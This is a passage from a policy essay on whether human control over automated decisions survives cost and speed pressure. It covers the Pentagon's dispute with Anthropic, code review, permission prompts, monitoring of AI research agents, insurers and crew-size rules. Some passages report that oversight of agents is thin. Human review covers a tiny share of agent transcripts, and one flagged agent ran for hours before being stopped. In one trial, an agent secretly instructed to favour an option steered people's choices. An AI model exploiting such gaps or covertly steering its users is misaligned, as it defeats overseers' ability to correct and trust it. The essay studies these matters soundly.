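| Title 10, section 3252 | Federal district court in San Francisco | Unlawful (August 27) | The ruling was still in effect after the other court decided |
| Title 41, section 4713 | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit | Upheld, 2 to 1 (September 25) | The designation stands while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

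In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it, which violated the First Amendment. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other "black box" models and had kept negotiating a contract after the ban. Lin also wrote that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, so her ruling gave Anthropic no right to impose its limits on the department.

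The appeals court accepted the department's fear that Claude could fail it. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could shut down and cause important operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

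Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

### A company that wanted the limit

Anthropic defended the limit, at a cost it puts in the billions of dollars, and Defense Secretary Hegseth tried to remove it. The commercial argument implies the reverse, that officers would defend human control and a company would sell whatever its customer will pay for. Hegseth may have had other motives, but in an April order reproduced by The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, the appeals court called Anthropic's refusal to authorize the two uses "the impetus for the determination".

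The reversal is only partial, because Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mostly about reliability. Amodei wrote that such weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that current AI was not dependable enough to run them, so a better model would satisfy the objection. The war-college officer who would accept a strike system without an accountable human if it were accurate enough reasons the same way. The surveillance limit has a different basis, since a more capable model makes mass surveillance easier. Anthropic was also restricting a customer's decisions, which is different from keeping people in control of its own. And if Hegseth was right that no other vendor had raised these concerns, Anthropic's restraint mainly moved the work to its competitors.

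The Pentagon did not say that it wanted Claude to fire weapons. The Congressional Research Service notes that the department is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon. But officials insisted that the choice was theirs. In April, Todd Blanche of the Justice Department wrote that military authority and operational control belong to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", as quoted by Fox News. The America First Policy Institute, which filed the only outside brief for the government in the appeals court, objects to a supplier "reserving a private veto over lawful operations" because voters can remove a president but not a company's directors.

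That is a serious argument, and it sounds very much like command culture. As in the fight over nuclear locks, the military side was resisting an outsider's restriction on its freedom to act. A wish for control can therefore lead armed forces to oppose a cap on autonomy that someone else sets.

The Pentagon holds that its own Directive 3000.09 should govern autonomous weapons, whatever a supplier prefers. But the directive is stricter than the law. If the department relaxed the directive, a contract for all lawful uses would allow the newly permitted uses too. Anthropic's clause would have stayed in place until Anthropic agreed to change it. The protection offered by the Pentagon's reply therefore depends on the department's future policy.

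### Orders to move faster

In 2026 the policy moved toward speed. On January 9, Hegseth issued the Pentagon's AI strategy, which has a section headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". In that section he ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. From then on, Anthropic was asking for an exception to a general rule.

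In June the president directed the military and the national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). NSPM-11, a memorandum issued the same month, ordered an update of Directive 3000.09. A 2023 law requires that Congress be told of any change to the directive within 30 days and given an explanation. Another law requires a yearly report on autonomous weapons through 2029. These laws let Congress monitor changes to the policy, but it would have to pass a new law to block one.

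Hegseth then announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30. Under an internal memo of November 30, obtained by DefenseScoop, the Pentagon is to send the president its choice of commander by January 7, 2027, and the command is to begin operating by October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new unified command needs authorization from Congress, but according to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress does not pass legislation.

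The command's approved mission is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly while "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy weapons with cheap ones. Uncrewed drones need not be autonomous, but a command that bought a million drones and gave each its own pilot would need a million pilots. A force that wins by fielding more machines than its enemy therefore has to consider wages, as does an insurer with forty claims reviewers. Paying one person to supervise fifty drones is far cheaper than paying fifty people to fly them.

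The memo also requires the services to create career fields for robotics. Pilots have had a professional reason to resist drones, but officers who rise through a robotics branch will have a professional reason to favor them, and one of those officers may someday decide how much autonomy the machines get. A culture that once slowed automation could then come to favor it, even if officers remain just as attached to command.

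### Congress and the Geneva talks

The main resistance to this push has come from legislators and smaller states. On June 10, 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the fiscal 2027 defense authorization bill, which would require systems that let commanders and operators "exercise ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) report in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* that Senator Mark Kelly had sought a guarantee that humans keep authority over lethal force. The committee's text borrows heavily from a bill he wrote with Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

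The draft would make the phrase more specific than "appropriate levels of human judgment" has been. The Arms Control Association reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control, and that the system would have to record how it selected targets. A new repository would collect reports of failures and near misses. But a human can be responsible for a system without authorizing its attacks. A Phalanx in automatic mode, for example, could meet the requirements for supervision and stopping. The draft also calls for the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, while the testing office that would check the systems faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

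The draft is much stricter on nuclear weapons. It would turn existing policy into law by banning the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate one. Unlike a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, it would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, so a president could personally decide to launch using a target list drawn up by AI.

The committee's language will not become law unless both chambers pass it and the president signs it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a text dated December 8, has section headings on autonomy for uncrewed ships and autonomous defenses against small drones. No heading in its procurement and research titles refers to human judgment or responsibility, although the Senate's wording could appear elsewhere in the bill, which has nine divisions. The Center for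 American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* had urged Congress to include strong limits. For now, "ultimate human responsibility" is a committee's proposal and should not count as a limit the armed forces have accepted.

International talks produced even less. At a UN conference in Geneva that ended on November 21, about 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. The United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The News International. The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block an agreement. Delegates agreed to work for two more years toward a possible accord but did not decide whether it would be binding.

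Seven countries, including Austria, Ireland, New Zealand and Panama, had proposed opening negotiations on a rulebook, but none is a leading military power. A country gives up little by banning weapons it doesn't expect to build. The opponents have more to lose, and some may also doubt that rivals would obey a rule so hard to verify. The states best placed to show that a cap can survive real military pressure have declined to accept a binding one.

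### Control when delay costs battles

There is no clear public case from Ukraine or Iran of an armed force accepting losses in battle to keep a human in control of decisions. Fiber-guided drones come closest, but the armies that fly them may be accepting losses for accuracy rather than for human control.

Nuclear weapons are the best remaining candidate for a case where armed forces keep humans in control even though speed rewards automation. A president who learns of incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond, yet governments have still left the decision to a person. But a person can decide something in minutes, which isn't possible in the seconds before a missile hits a ship. No nuclear power has yet had to choose between keeping a human in control and losing its missiles to a real attack.

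Command culture seems to survive the pressure for speed in that officers and their civilian superiors keep the authority to decide whether to use a machine. Captains decide when to switch Aegis to automatic, and the Pentagon fought a supplier in two courts over who sets the terms for using Claude. Officers and their superiors are much more willing to give up approval of what the machine does next. Where they keep that approval, the number of recommendations can be so large that they approve them without exercising judgment. An autonomy cap for firms would have to protect human control over individual decisions, which armed forces have found hardest to keep.

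## Do firms remove human decisions when it saves money?

Officers can approve an AI system's targets faster than they can judge them, and employees may do the same with an AI agent's work. Most managers say they want people to check what AI produces, but they can say so without spending the wages and time that checking requires. What firms do once their agents produce more than employees can read is better evidence than what managers say.

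### What German managers say about review

Rost and Stephany (2026), in *Will AI Replace Juniors?*, ran an experiment on managers from 1,435 German firms in manufacturing and the information economy, which includes software, media and consulting. The questionnaire went to chief executives by post in mid-2026. Each manager imagined that the firm had a lasting need for more capacity in entry-level work. About half, chosen at random, read that the work was standardized, such as maintaining data or answering recurring customer questions. The others read that it required professional judgment, such as interpreting information or preparing recommendations for individual clients.

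Managers then rated, from 1 to 5, how important it would be for a human to critically review the AI's results. The average was 4.32 for standardized work and about 0.15 points higher for complex work. They also rated how likely they would be to use AI instead of hiring someone. The type of work mattered much more for this rating, which averaged 3.21 for standardized work and 0.54 points lower for complex work.

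The review score could not rise much, because 4.32 is already close to the top of the scale. The question also did not include a price. A manager willing to pay $10 per review and one willing to pay ten cents could both answer 5, but only the first might keep the reviewer in the earlier insurance example.

Hiring plans give a little more evidence of what firms will pay for. Before reading the scenario, managers said how they expected AI to change their hiring over the next two years. For experienced employees, 65 percent expected no effect, 24.9 percent expected to hire fewer and 10.1 percent expected to hire more. Rost and Stephany had predicted an increase, reasoning that someone with expertise has to judge the AI's output. Firms may instead plan to move their current experienced employees from doing the work to checking it. Managers may also sincerely value review, since those at firms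 that used more kinds of AI rated it slightly higher than others did.

### Code review when output doubles

A pull request is a developer's proposed change to a program. A colleague usually reads it before it merges into the product.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company did not limit spending on AI tools. By April 2026, the average active developer was producing 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company labeled about 90 percent of them as AI-written.

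Human review changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an automated tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approved by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |

The number of developers who reviewed code at the company rose by half, but pull requests more than tripled, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month and approved about twice as many as before without comment.

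People at the company probably did more reviewing in total than ever. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 in April 2026. If the percentages in the table cover roughly the same period, the number a person looked at rose from 89 to about 211, while the number nobody looked at rose ninefold, from 11 to about 99.

Late in the study, the company began letting AI review and approve some changes without a person. Delay explains this better than wages do. After the target was in place, AI-written changes took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same developers' other changes. Wages are a weaker explanation because the company was spending freely. Its monthly bill for one coding tool, Claude Code, rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months.

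Despite the missing reviews, the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to an unusual number of bug fixes in the following two weeks. Both would probably have risen if human reviewers had been catching many serious errors. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss outages, defects nobody has noticed yet, and code that is becoming harder to maintain. On this evidence, the company may well have given up checks that were not worth the wait. It also bore much of the loss from its own bad code, so this is not a clear case of a firm saving money at other people's expense.

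This company was unusually keen on AI, but there are signs of the same pressure elsewhere. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of how developers review code, found that 13 to 23 percent of respondents let AI write review comments autonomously, while 39 to 46 percent kept a person involved. Interviews suggested that developers turned to AI because they had more code to review, but the results did not suggest that AI review had solved that problem.

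*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and this rate held steady. The rate for AI-written pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very productive people may account for it. Among people who run whole fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before coding agents were in use, to below 30 percent. The low starting rate suggests that these people were always less inclined to wait for a colleague.

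### Permission prompts

A coding agent can also ask its user for permission before each action, such as running a command that deletes files. This is the strictest form of human authorization, and many users turn it off when the software has that option.

Anthropic published a study of its agent, Claude Code, in February 2026. According to the technology news site The Decoder, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in 9 percent of work steps compared with 5 percent for new users. They seem to have moved from authorizing each action to supervising the agent and stepping in when something looked wrong.

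Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users who still receive permission prompts approve 97 percent of them. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Users object more often to the agent's plans for a piece of work, rejecting 39 percent of them.

An approval rate of 97 percent could mean nearly all the commands were safe. To find out whether people were checking, Anthropic had a research firm pay 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks, and one prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the dangerous commands, and their rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, an automated check that blocks risky actions, stopped 89 percent of the same commands.

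In the earlier insurance example, with a 2 percent error rate, the same fall in *k* would cut the value of a review from $17 to $5 per claim, below its $10 cost.

Testers in an artificial environment had less reason to be careful than developers protecting their own systems. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agent run for hours. But its data from real work is consistent with the test results. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user did not explicitly request, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. An AI model graded the harm. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

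In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default in Claude Code for individual subscribers and teams, and in October it announced the same change for most of its apps. Among business customers, auto mode users complete about 25 percent more pull requests, although keen users may have been more likely to adopt it. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

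Anthropic analyzed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that the typical task people gave the agent rose in value by about 25 percent between October 2025 and April 2026. If mistakes in more valuable work cost more, users have more reason to check it, but they check the larger choices and leave the individual commands to the agent.

Anthropic's experiment supports removing this kind of prompt for safety as well as speed. A rule requiring a person to approve every command would have kept the less reliable check. This is a problem for an autonomy cap based on approvals, even at a firm that cares a great deal about harm.

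### How AI companies run their own research

AI companies also use agents to develop new AI systems. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous behavior, call the transfer of this work to agents "handoff". They report that AI led under 1 percent of research and development work in February 2026 and 26 percent in August, and that people review less than 0.01 percent of what the agents do.

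The first figure comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and covers only that company. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic sorted about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July into categories. Claude then investigated how employees and agents carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was. An AI system was therefore judging the extent of its own role, and no outside evaluator had yet checked the ratings.

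On Anthropic's scale, AI "leads" when it completes most of a task from a general request while people supervise, correct it and approve the result. In the 26 percent of work, people have therefore given up most of the steps but are still supposed to approve the outcome. Anthropic rated none of the measured work as fully autonomous.

Anthropic's monitoring programs flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, each a record of what an agent did. This is one or two in every thousand, so the agents must produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. People read about 50 of them, which is at most 0.0001 percent. An OpenAI report from March 2026 implies a higher rate, between 0.001 and 0.01 percent of the work of the company's coding agents. The Apollo researchers' figure of "less than 0.01 percent" covers both companies.

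But the figure covers only safety reviews, in which people look for signs that an agent has behaved dangerously. It excludes engineers who read an agent's code before using it, so it does not show that employees ignore 99.99 percent of what agents produce. Safety staff do depend almost entirely on programs to choose what they see, since they read only about one in 2,000 of even the flagged transcripts at Anthropic.

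An agent may have a long time to act before a person stops it. Pistillo and colleagues cite an incident at OpenAI in which a monitoring program flagged an agent's behavior within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the agent two and a half hours after that.

The companies have a strong incentive to reduce these waits. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported in June 2026 that human code review had become the bottleneck inside Anthropic, and the company has since found that Claude's sessions spend about 80 percent of their time waiting for a person. Speeding up one part of a process makes the remaining parts a larger share of the total time, a principle computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. If a project takes ten days of work and two days of approvals, and agents cut the work to one day, approvals grow from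 a sixth of the total time to two-thirds. Removing them would then make the project three times as fast.

Chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees still decide whether to begin a costly training run or release a model. Pistillo and colleagues describe decision-making as the part of the handoff to AI that has advanced least. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes one project in which agents designed every experiment while people set the direction.

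Pistillo and colleagues expect the companies to delegate some of these larger decisions soon. They want governments to require more disclosure, so they have a reason to stress how fast things are moving. But they are right that the companies have not made clear which decisions they will reserve for people however capable AI becomes. In a November filing for its public share sale, Anthropic said it was considering human approval for "certain decisions" but did not say which ones. Until a company names those decisions, it has no autonomy cap, and its executives can change their current practice at any time.

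A person who keeps the final decision may still follow the machine's lead. In a trial by Anthropic researchers that Pistillo and colleagues cite, 86 percent of the time people chose the option that their AI agent had secret instructions to favor. Measuring the agent's influence requires comparing this rate with how often they would have chosen the same option without it.

### Health insurers and the nominal human

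Software companies suffer from many of their own agents' mistakes, but when a health insurer wrongly refuses a claim, the patient bears most of the loss. In two American cases, the insurer kept a doctor in the process, but the doctor's role in the decision was in doubt.

In March 2023, the nonprofit news organization ProPublica described a system at the insurer Cigna. Software checked each claim against a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna covered for each diagnosis. When a claim did not match the list, a company doctor signed the denial, often in a batch with many others and, according to former employees, without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

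That comes to about 100 hours of doctors' time. Giving each claim five minutes would have taken 25,000 hours. ProPublica also reported that Cigna expected only about 5 percent of patients to appeal. If that was right, Cigna would have borne only about a twentieth of the loss from wrongful denials, even if every appeal succeeded.

Cigna disputed the report, saying that the software sped up payment for routine tests and that nobody went without care because the reviews took place after treatment. A patient could still be left with the bill, however. The system was a simple matching program and did not need AI. AI can sort claims that no fixed list can handle, so an insurer could use it to extend the same arrangement to much more complicated cases.

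The dispute over UnitedHealth concerns a program called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation center after leaving the hospital. Patients' families sued the company in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. They alleged that it stopped paying for care early by relying on the estimates instead of doctors' judgment. They also alleged that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed, although only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. The 90 percent figure does not mean that 90 percent of all denials were wrong, because patients with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

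UnitedHealth replied that the program only helps plan care and that physicians make the coverage decisions. Physicians could make those decisions even if the program largely determined the results. STAT, a health news site, reported in 2023 that managers wanted employees to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the program predicted. A physician who signs a denial at the end of such a process formally makes the decision, but the target leaves little room for judgment.

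In February 2025, Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he allowed two claims based on the insurance contract to proceed. UnitedHealth's plan documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The ruling let the families argue in court that the company had broken that promise, but did not decide whether it had. An insurer that promises a human decision may therefore have to show that a human made it.

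*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026), an essay without new data, uses the term "fictional human oversight" for this kind of arrangement, in which reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. By ProPublica's account, Cigna's doctors lacked time and evidence. If STAT is right, UnitedHealth's employees lacked authority, and more time would not have helped them, because a manager would have objected if they often disagreed with the program.

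A nominal reviewer can be useful to a firm even if they catch no errors, because the firm can use their signature to tell patients, courts and regulators that a doctor decided. In the decision rule, this gives the firm a reason to keep a reviewer whose *k* is close to zero, as long as the review costs very little, as it does when it takes 1.2 seconds of a doctor's time.

### When firms pay for removing people

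Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant had handled two-thirds of customer-service chats in its first month, a workload the company compared to that of 700 full-time employees. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had given too much weight to cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people so that customers could always reach a human.

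Klarna's reversal was smaller than it sounds, because the assistant kept handling most chats. The new employees gave customers an alternative to the assistant but did not approve its answers. Still, Klarna found that it had cut costs too far. Its customers could tell that the service was worse, and many could easily pay some other way. A patient insured through an employer, however, usually has to wait months to switch plans and may have only a few to choose from.

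Courts can make a firm pay for an automated system's mistakes even if the firm loses no customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had asked the airline's chatbot about discounted fares for people traveling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied, incorrectly, that he could apply for the discount after the trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

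The principle behind the ruling matters more than the amount awarded. If the chatbot had misled 1,000 passengers and only one had gone to the tribunal, Air Canada would have paid 81 cents per misled passenger. An airline in that position would sooner correct or remove the chatbot than pay people to check every answer.

Insurance may have a larger effect. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion, covering any use of AI, for some other types of liability policy. A firm whose policy excludes its agent's mistakes has to pay for them itself, so it gains more from a reviewer who catches them. But an exclusion for any use of AI applies even if a person approved the result, so hiring a reviewer would not restore the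 firm's cover. Insurers would encourage human review more directly if they excluded only the decisions that no person had checked.

### Which decisions firms give up first

Some people in business will give up money to keep a decision for its own sake. Bartling, Fehr and Herz measured this in a laboratory experiment, *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Participants acting as bosses could make a choice about a risky project themselves or delegate it to someone else, and they stated the minimum effort the other person would have to make before they would delegate. Each answer identified two gambles, one with the decision and one without it, that the boss considered equally good. Later, the researchers offered the same gambles with no decision attached and asked what guaranteed sum the participants would accept in place of each.

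A person who cared only about the money would have valued the two gambles equally. On average, participants placed a value about 17 percent higher on the gamble that came from handing over the decision, so they had been giving up roughly that much to stay in charge. This difference measures *v* in the decision rule, and it appeared without a command culture.

This wish to decide does little to protect the claims reviewer, though. The participants paid to keep their *own* decisions, and a manager who replaces forty reviewers gives up only other people's. The manager may even gain control, because a program applies the firm's rules more consistently than forty employees would. A chief executive who let an agent decide when to release a product, however, would give up his or her own decision. Since executives also choose what the firm automates, their wish to decide protects few decisions below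 their own level.

That may be why AI companies have kept their go/no-go decisions, but cost could also explain it. A company makes few such decisions, a mistake could be ruinous, and an extra day of thought is a small part of a training run that lasts for weeks. The two explanations lead to different predictions for what happens as AI improves. The Next Web reports that in an Anthropic experiment on choosing the next step in real research, Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026. If executives keep decisions only because their judgment is better, they will hand over more of them as such numbers rise. If they enjoy deciding, they may keep the decisions longer, until a faster rival makes that too expensive.

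Firms first give up the human decisions that are numerous, made by junior employees, and slow down a much faster machine. Approving a coding agent's commands is the clearest example, and reading routine code changes seems to be next. Firms give up a decision more readily when mistakes can be undone, but this is not essential when a mistake harms an outsider who is unlikely to complain, such as someone whose insurance claim is refused. Firms rarely announce that they have removed a human decision. More often, the number of cases grows faster than the number of reviewers, so each case gets less attention.

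Firms keep people in charge of decisions that are infrequent, large and dangerous to the firm itself, such as what to build, when to release it and how much money to commit. They also bring people back where customers notice bad service and can leave. Most firms would therefore find it easy to accept an autonomy cap that reserved only the largest decisions for people, since they already do most of what it would require. They would have more reason to resist a cap that covered individual claims or code changes, because they would have to pay reviewers and wait for them.

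## Can rules keep humans in place against commercial interest?

Regulators require airlines and railroads to keep crew members whom some companies would like to remove. In 2026, airliners still carry a second pilot and most American freight trains still carry a second crew member, but robotaxis have no driver. Companies in all three industries could save on wages, so the desire to save cannot explain the difference.

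### Two pilots in an airliner

European rules require two pilots in commercial jets and in any other commercial aircraft with more than nine passenger seats. Aircraft manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other slept, so that long flights could carry fewer pilots. A later step might leave only one pilot on board.

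EASA commissioned Dutch and German research centers to study the idea. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on interviews, a large survey and two simulator experiments. They concluded that safety equivalent to that of two pilots "can currently not be demonstrated".

Much of the difficulty came from losing the help that a colleague in the next seat gives without being asked. In an earlier simulation, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that the other pilot was incapacitated. The sensors that the researchers examined were less accurate than a colleague, who can see sweating or strange inputs and ask what is wrong. A second pilot woken to help can be groggy for up to 35 minutes. The lone pilot also could not leave the seat during a shift of about two and a half hours, although healthy pilots need a toilet break roughly every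 two hours.

In one simulated flight, a pilot flying alone made a mistake in choosing an airport to divert to. The automation let the mistake through, and the other pilot caught it only after coming back. This single case does not show how often this happens.

The manufacturers had not given Rutten and colleagues details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so the researchers could not credit those systems with making the flight safer. This missing evidence counted against removing the second pilot. If EASA had needed to prove that the second pilot was necessary, the same missing evidence would have helped the manufacturers.

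EASA has since said that it needs more research and new cockpit technology before it can recommend single-pilot flights, according to AIN's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025). Goytia's *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* (2025) reported that the agency had already moved its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. The European pilots' association told the magazine FLYER that the single-pilot idea has stalled for now.

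The rule has not yet faced much commercial pressure, though. The researchers expected the cruise proposal to leave most of an airline's costs unchanged and to add some for automation and training. Airlines would save more only if regulators also relaxed the limits on pilots' working hours, and the researchers saw no sign of that. Flying with one pilot throughout would save far more.

Airliners have lost a crew member before. Many once carried a flight engineer, and American pilots fought to keep a third person in the cockpit of new jets. In 1981 a presidential task force concluded that two pilots could fly those jets safely, and the flight engineer disappeared as airlines replaced their older planes. This happened because of evidence that automation could do the engineer's job, even though the pilots' union was still strong and anyone could still check how many people were in the cockpit.

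### Two people on a freight train

American trains had crews of about five in the 1960s and two by the 1990s. The engineer now does nearly all the driving, while the conductor manages the cars, talks to dispatchers and handles breakdowns. No federal regulation specifically set a minimum crew size until 2024, when the Federal Railroad Administration made two people the default.

In July 2013 a train with a one-person crew derailed at Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, and the crude oil it carried exploded and killed 47 people. The US Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) proposed a rule requiring two-person crews in 2016. It withdrew the proposal in 2019, during Donald Trump's first term, because its accident data did not show that one-person crews were less safe. A rail union challenged the withdrawal, and a federal appeals court overturned the FRA's decision in 2021. The FRA proposed a two-person rule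 again in 2022, and more than 98 percent of about 13,500 public comments supported it.

Six railroads and two industry groups sued. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit upheld the rule 2–1 on August 11, 2026, in *Florida East Coast Railway LLC v. Federal Railroad Administration*.

The railroads argued that the FRA had no data showing that two people are safer than one. FreightWaves' *Federal court upholds challenge to FRA’s two-person rail crew rule*, whose headline gets the outcome backward, mentions an industry-commissioned study that found no concrete evidence of a benefit. The FRA relied instead on research into how crews work together, the growing length of trains, and a rise of more than 40 percent in the rate of accidents caused by human error between 2013 and 2022. Judge Elizabeth Branch objected in dissent that the agency had not linked that rise to crew size. The FRA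 also had testimony from workers, including a former engineer who described how the conductor ran out onto the front of the locomotive to wave away a small child on the track who had not reacted to the horn or the bell.

Stories like this show that a conductor sometimes saves a life, but not how often. The judges in the majority accepted this as enough, reasoning that an agency charged with preventing rare disasters does not have to wait for them to happen. *Eleventh Circuit Upholds “Full Crew” Railroad Regulation, 2-1*, from NTU, a taxpayers' group that opposed the rule, says that one-person trains have been running safely. On the published evidence, a second crew member plausibly makes trains safer, but nobody has measured by how much.

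The rule's cost is also disputed. The FRA estimated $6.6 million over ten years, a tiny sum for the industry. The railroads replied that the estimate left out the largest cost, the wages they could no longer save. The court found no support for this claim in the record, partly because the rule lets a railroad switch to one person if it can show that doing so is safe.

The terms of that exception depend on the railroad's size and what it carries. Smaller railroads can keep long-standing one-person operations, and start new ones without hazardous cargo, by notifying the FRA and following some extra safety rules. The largest railroads, and others that want to begin carrying hazardous materials with one person, must submit a risk assessment, and the FRA approves the plan only if it is "as safe or safer" than using two people. PRIA's *One-Person Train Crews* (2026) summarizes one request, from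 the First Coast Railroad, on which the FRA took comments until May 14, 2026. The railroads complain that the standard is almost impossible to meet. On paper, the rule is not an autonomy cap, because a railroad with a good enough machine would no longer be bound by it. The same is true of the second-pilot requirement if EASA keeps to its test of equal safety.

The conductor has had more political support than the railroads expected. Trump's first administration withdrew the proposal, but his second defended the rule in court, and BLET, a union of locomotive engineers, gave it "full credit" for doing so. Reuters links the rule to a campaign by organized labor after a train carrying toxic chemicals derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in 2023. The accident made railroad safety a national issue, though it was poor evidence for a two-person minimum because the train had three people aboard.

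### The driver who left the car

California once required a test driver behind the wheel of every self-driving car. In 2018 it began offering permits for cars with nobody in the driver's seat, which companies such as Waymo needed to run a taxi service without paying drivers. The Teamsters union later backed bills to keep a trained person in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed them in 2023 and 2024.

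The injury record supports removing the taxi driver. Over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, Waymo reports 82 percent fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had, and 95 percent fewer with serious injuries or deaths (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). These are the company's own figures, but a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a similar reduction of 81 percent in injury crashes per mile, and 68 percent fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police (Axios, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates*).

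The cars' advantage over human drivers in all such crashes ranged from 76 percent in Phoenix to 35 percent in San Francisco. In Austin the cars did slightly worse than people, though the sample was small. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) also calls for better federal monitoring. The underlying study, *Rise of the machines*, reports that the researchers had to read and classify written crash reports, a method they consider unsustainable as the fleets grow.

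On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's freeway driving as an "imminent hazard to public safety," despite the company's good averages. Six days earlier, three of its cars had driven into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame. In another incident, a car had tried to get around highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. Nobody was hurt. After the ban, Waymo stopped driverless freeway rides everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

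It was the second such halt of the year. The department found that the corrections Waymo made after similar incidents in May had not worked. A crash rate averaged over millions of ordinary miles is a poor guide to what a car will do when a police officer blocks the road. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that Waymo's frequent software changes also make data from older miles less reliable.

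For now, Waymo has specialists back behind the wheel when it tests on freeways, where its self-driving system failed. On city streets, it gives more than half a million rides a week with nobody in the driver's seat. Remote staff can help a car in difficulty, but passengers cannot see them, and an inspector could not count them by looking into the cars.

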